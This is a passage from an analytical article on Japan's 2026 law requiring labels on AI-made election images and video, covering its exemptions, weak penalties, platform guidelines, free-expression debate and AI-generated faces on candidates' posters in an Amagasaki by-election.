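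The LDP, the Alliance and other parties sponsored the bill. A lower house committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, as the Communist Party's newspaper *Akahata* reported, and parliament enacted it on 13 July. The law takes effect on 1 March 2027. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation* (2026) reports that it will apply to the nationwide local elections expected that April. It doesn't apply to elections that officially began before 1 March, so it doesn't cover posts in the 2026 campaign.

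The labelling duty is in a new Article 142-5 of the election law. According to the text of the amending law, it falls on anyone who uses the internet to distribute campaign material containing an image or video that someone created or altered with AI. The distributor must make sure that viewers' screens correctly display that fact. The duty covers two kinds of material:

- material used to campaign for a candidate or party
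- material used to prevent someone's election, if distributed between the official start of the campaign and voting day

The article defines AI by reference to Japan's 2025 law on promoting the technology. That law's definition includes systems that artificially reproduce human abilities such as recognition, reasoning and judgement, so it isn't limited to generative AI. But the labelling duty mentions only images and video, so a cloned voice in an audio recording appears to be exempt. A fake made by hand without AI also appears to be exempt.

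The law exempts alterations that people would ordinarily consider minor, which should cover brightening a photograph, and pictures that nobody is likely to mistake for real footage. The ministry's outline gives illustrations and animation as examples of the second kind.

The law also requires everyone who uses the internet in connection with an election not to harm its fairness by publishing false or distorted information about candidates. It creates no penalty for breaking this rule or for omitting a label. It changes the election law's criminal provisions only through deletions that accompany the end of old restrictions on campaign email. Article 235 remains in force, so publishing a deceptive video can still be a crime, with or without a label.

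The law requires large platforms to take measures to reduce the harm that false, distorted or illegal material does to the fairness of elections. Platforms choose the measures themselves and must publish an account of them each year. The law does not ban platforms from spreading false information about candidates, although The Star's *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026) describes it that way.

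The ministry published draft guidelines on 23 October. *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案 収益化停止やAI画像の警告表示 総務省が意見募集* (春夏冬, 2026) describes them in detail. The guidelines recommend measures in nine areas, including labelling tools for users, warnings on AI material that platforms detect themselves, and an end to payments for harmful election posts. The public comment period closed on 24 November.

A platform faces no penalty for rejecting every recommended measure, because penalties apply only to the duty to publish. A company that fails to provide a report the minister has requested, or provides a false one, can be fined up to 500,000 yen. If it doesn't publish the annual account and then defies an order to do so, the fine can reach 100 million yen. The individual responsible for defying the order faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen.

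### The logo video under the new rules

If someone posted an identical video during a campaign in April 2027, they would have to label it only if they were using it to help or defeat a candidate. A clip made purely for advertising money might not need a label, even if it misled just as many people. The duty to label material against a candidate also begins only with the official campaign. Had the rule applied in 2026, an attack on the new party would have needed no label during the 11 days between the merger agreement and the campaign's start on 27 January, unless it also promoted a rival.

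The visible errors probably wouldn't exempt the video. A still shadow is easy to miss on a phone, and the scene resembles an ordinary press conference, so viewers could mistake it for real footage. The dancing video is less clearly covered, because its picture was realistic but its subject was absurd. The legal test is whether viewers could mistake the picture for something actually filmed, and no court has decided how much an absurd subject matters.

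An honest maker would add a label and could then leave the video online. Viewers would learn from the label that the picture was made with AI, but not that the emblem was false. Some might assume that the maker had used AI to illustrate a real decision by the party. The maker could also put the label where few people would look, because the law doesn't specify its wording, size or position. 春夏冬 notes that experts on a ministry panel raised this problem and that the US state of Utah requires specific wording and embedded provenance data.

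An anonymous maker who wanted to deceive voters would leave the label off. That would break the law, but without a penalty the police would have no offence to investigate unless the video also violated Article 235 or defamed someone. The missing label could still help a prosecutor, because once labelling is compulsory, deliberately omitting it from a realistic fake suggests that the maker wanted viewers to believe the scene.

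The duty falls on whoever distributes the material, even if someone else made it, so a person who downloads the video and posts it again to attack Noda must add a label. The law makes no exception for people who don't know that AI was involved. It is unclear whether pressing a repost button counts as distribution, but the handbook's treatment of quotations suggests that quoting the video with a new comment does. A fact-checker who posts the clip to expose it has no duty to label it, because they aren't trying to defeat a candidate.

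A platform that pays for views of the video must act against election misinformation in general. Under the draft guidelines, it could stop the payments, add a warning or rank the clip lower. It could also keep paying for this clip and rely on other measures, such as promoting official party websites. It would then have to describe those measures in its annual report, which voters might not see until long after the election.

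The new rules will therefore mainly affect identifiable people who care about their reputation, such as candidates, party staff and well-known supporters. A campaign that posts an unlabelled AI attack will give its opponents an easy and legitimate complaint. Someone with a disposable account has much less reason to comply.

### Arguments for and against the law

The main argument for the rules is that voters need to know whether they are watching a real recording. Yoshimasa Hayashi, then internal affairs minister, called the rules extremely important for fair elections, The Star reported. The National Governors' Association had already asked for new regulation of social media in campaigns. When the law passed, Nagano Prefecture published a statement that thanked parliament for reflecting that request and described fake videos and smears as shaking the foundations of democracy.

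The law also leaves AI content legal. A candidate with little money can still use AI to make campaign videos, and a critic can still mock a party leader, as long as realistic pictures have a label. The law doesn't require an official to decide whether a political claim is true.

The rules on false information pose a greater threat to free expression. If the government decided during a campaign which claims platforms should remove, it could suppress criticism of itself. Hayashi told Toyo Keizai in September that the government cannot intervene to declare a claim misinformation. According to *SNS規制は効くのか。誰が確かめるのか* (Furuta, 2026), Ichiro Aisawa, one of the bill's sponsors, cited the same concern as the reason for leaving the measures to platforms and attaching no penalties.

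The draft guidelines go further in this direction. They don't give specific examples of harmful posts, because platforms might treat them as a list of things to delete. They also call deletion inappropriate when a milder measure would work, and recommend that platforms tell affected users what action was taken and why.

Kazunori Kawamura, a professor at Takushoku University who sits on a ministry study group, sees a drawback to this caution. He told J-CAST in June that nobody can police false information without a stated standard for what is false. Japanese and foreign companies will disagree about what measures are necessary, and a platform could treat similar videos of two politicians differently. The bill felt like a stopgap to him, and he thought a detailed debate would have taken too long and revived the allegations about videos made for Takaichi's campaign.

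Satirists have a different objection, which is that a realistic parody often depends on a moment of uncertainty that a label removes. The exception for pictures that nobody would mistake for real footage protects cartoons and obviously artificial scenes, and Jiji Press' *Japan to Require Labels on AI-Created Content during Elections* (2026) shows that the parties had agreed on this limit by late May. A convincing imitation still needs a label. That seems a reasonable burden during a short campaign, since the joke can stay online and the maker risks no punishment for a mistaken judgement.

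Critics of the law most often object that it has no penalties. The News International's *Japan enacts new election law mandating AI labels on social media* (2026) contrasts it with the European Union's rules, which allow large fines. The article cites a suggestion by the business newspaper Nikkei that Japan wanted to avoid the kind of friction those fines have caused between the EU and the United States. Penalties would not solve the problem of finding anonymous posters, but they would give large platforms a reason to choose effective measures over cheap ones.

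Furuta considers the draft guidelines sensible but points out that outsiders cannot check whether they work. A platform can count the accounts it stopped paying, but independent researchers need data on what circulated to find out whether voters then saw fewer false videos. TikTok doesn't offer its research tool in Japan, and X charges for access to much of its data. The European Union gives approved researchers a legal right to data, but in December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing access to public data.

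Such data make it possible to check complaints about one-sided videos. For the Okinawa governor's election of September 2026, researchers and six regional newspapers found 7,819 YouTube videos about the race, with about 183 million views in total. The two main candidates' official accounts received only around 1.5 per cent of those views. Of the 100 most-watched videos, 60 were negative about Denny Tamaki and none were negative about his main opponent, Genta Koja. The figures don't show how many of the videos were false or made with AI.

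Labels could also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. If 20 of 100 realistic campaign clips are AI-made and their makers label 15 of them, only 5 of the 85 unlabelled clips are fake. The chance that an unlabelled clip is fake falls from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent, so viewers have good reason to trust unlabelled clips more. But the remaining five fakes come from people who ignored the rule, who are the most likely to be trying to deceive.

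*The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), by Pennycook and colleagues, found a similar effect in experiments. Putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. The study tested fact-check warnings on news headlines, not AI labels on video, so the size of the effect could differ. The draft guidelines partly address this problem by recommending that platforms themselves detect unlabelled AI material and warn users, but detectors remain unreliable.

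### AI-generated candidates' posters in Amagasaki

A by-election on 15 November 2026 in Amagasaki, Hyogo Prefecture, exposed a gap that the new law will not close. Twelve candidates competed for one city council seat, and at least four had posters with faces that appeared to be AI-made. According to News On Japan's *AI-Generated Election Posters Spark Controversy in Japan*, an election official who had met Hiroyoshi Hara, one of the four, said the man on Hara's poster looked nothing like him.

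Hikoharu Konishi, a former prefectural assembly member, or his secretary had submitted all four candidates' registrations. Konishi told Kansai TV that AI had produced the face on one poster and that the other pictures were also only "images", not portraits. The city's election commission said it could not order the removal of an unsuitable picture because of freedom of expression and of political activity.

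Parliament tightened the rules for election posters in 2025, after candidates in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo put up indecent and unrelated material. According to Shinagawa ward's summary of the revision, a poster must display the candidate's name clearly and must not defame others, offend public decency or advertise a business. The rules do not require a picture of the candidate. During the 2026 campaign, Kobe Shimbun noted that the rule on keeping posters dignified had no concrete standards.

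The offence of publishing false facts doesn't easily fit such a video either. When the aim is to help a candidate win, Article 235 covers only false information on listed subjects, such as the person's occupation, career, party membership and endorsements, and a false face isn't one of them. The article covers any false information only when the aim is to make a candidate lose.

The city could use public money to reimburse each candidate's poster costs up to about 610,000 yen, or about 2.4 million yen for all four. The head of a poster company told Kansai TV that a supplier could make a large profit by charging nearly the full amount for a picture that AI had produced almost for free. Konishi replied that the costs were a matter for the supplier and that the candidates had followed the law. All four lost but received enough votes to recover their deposits of 300,000 yen each. It isn't known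 how much any of them claimed for posters.

The labelling law would not have changed this, because it covers only material distributed online. From March 2027, a candidate who posts a realistic AI portrait online as campaign material will have to label it, but can still use the same portrait on a street poster without a label.
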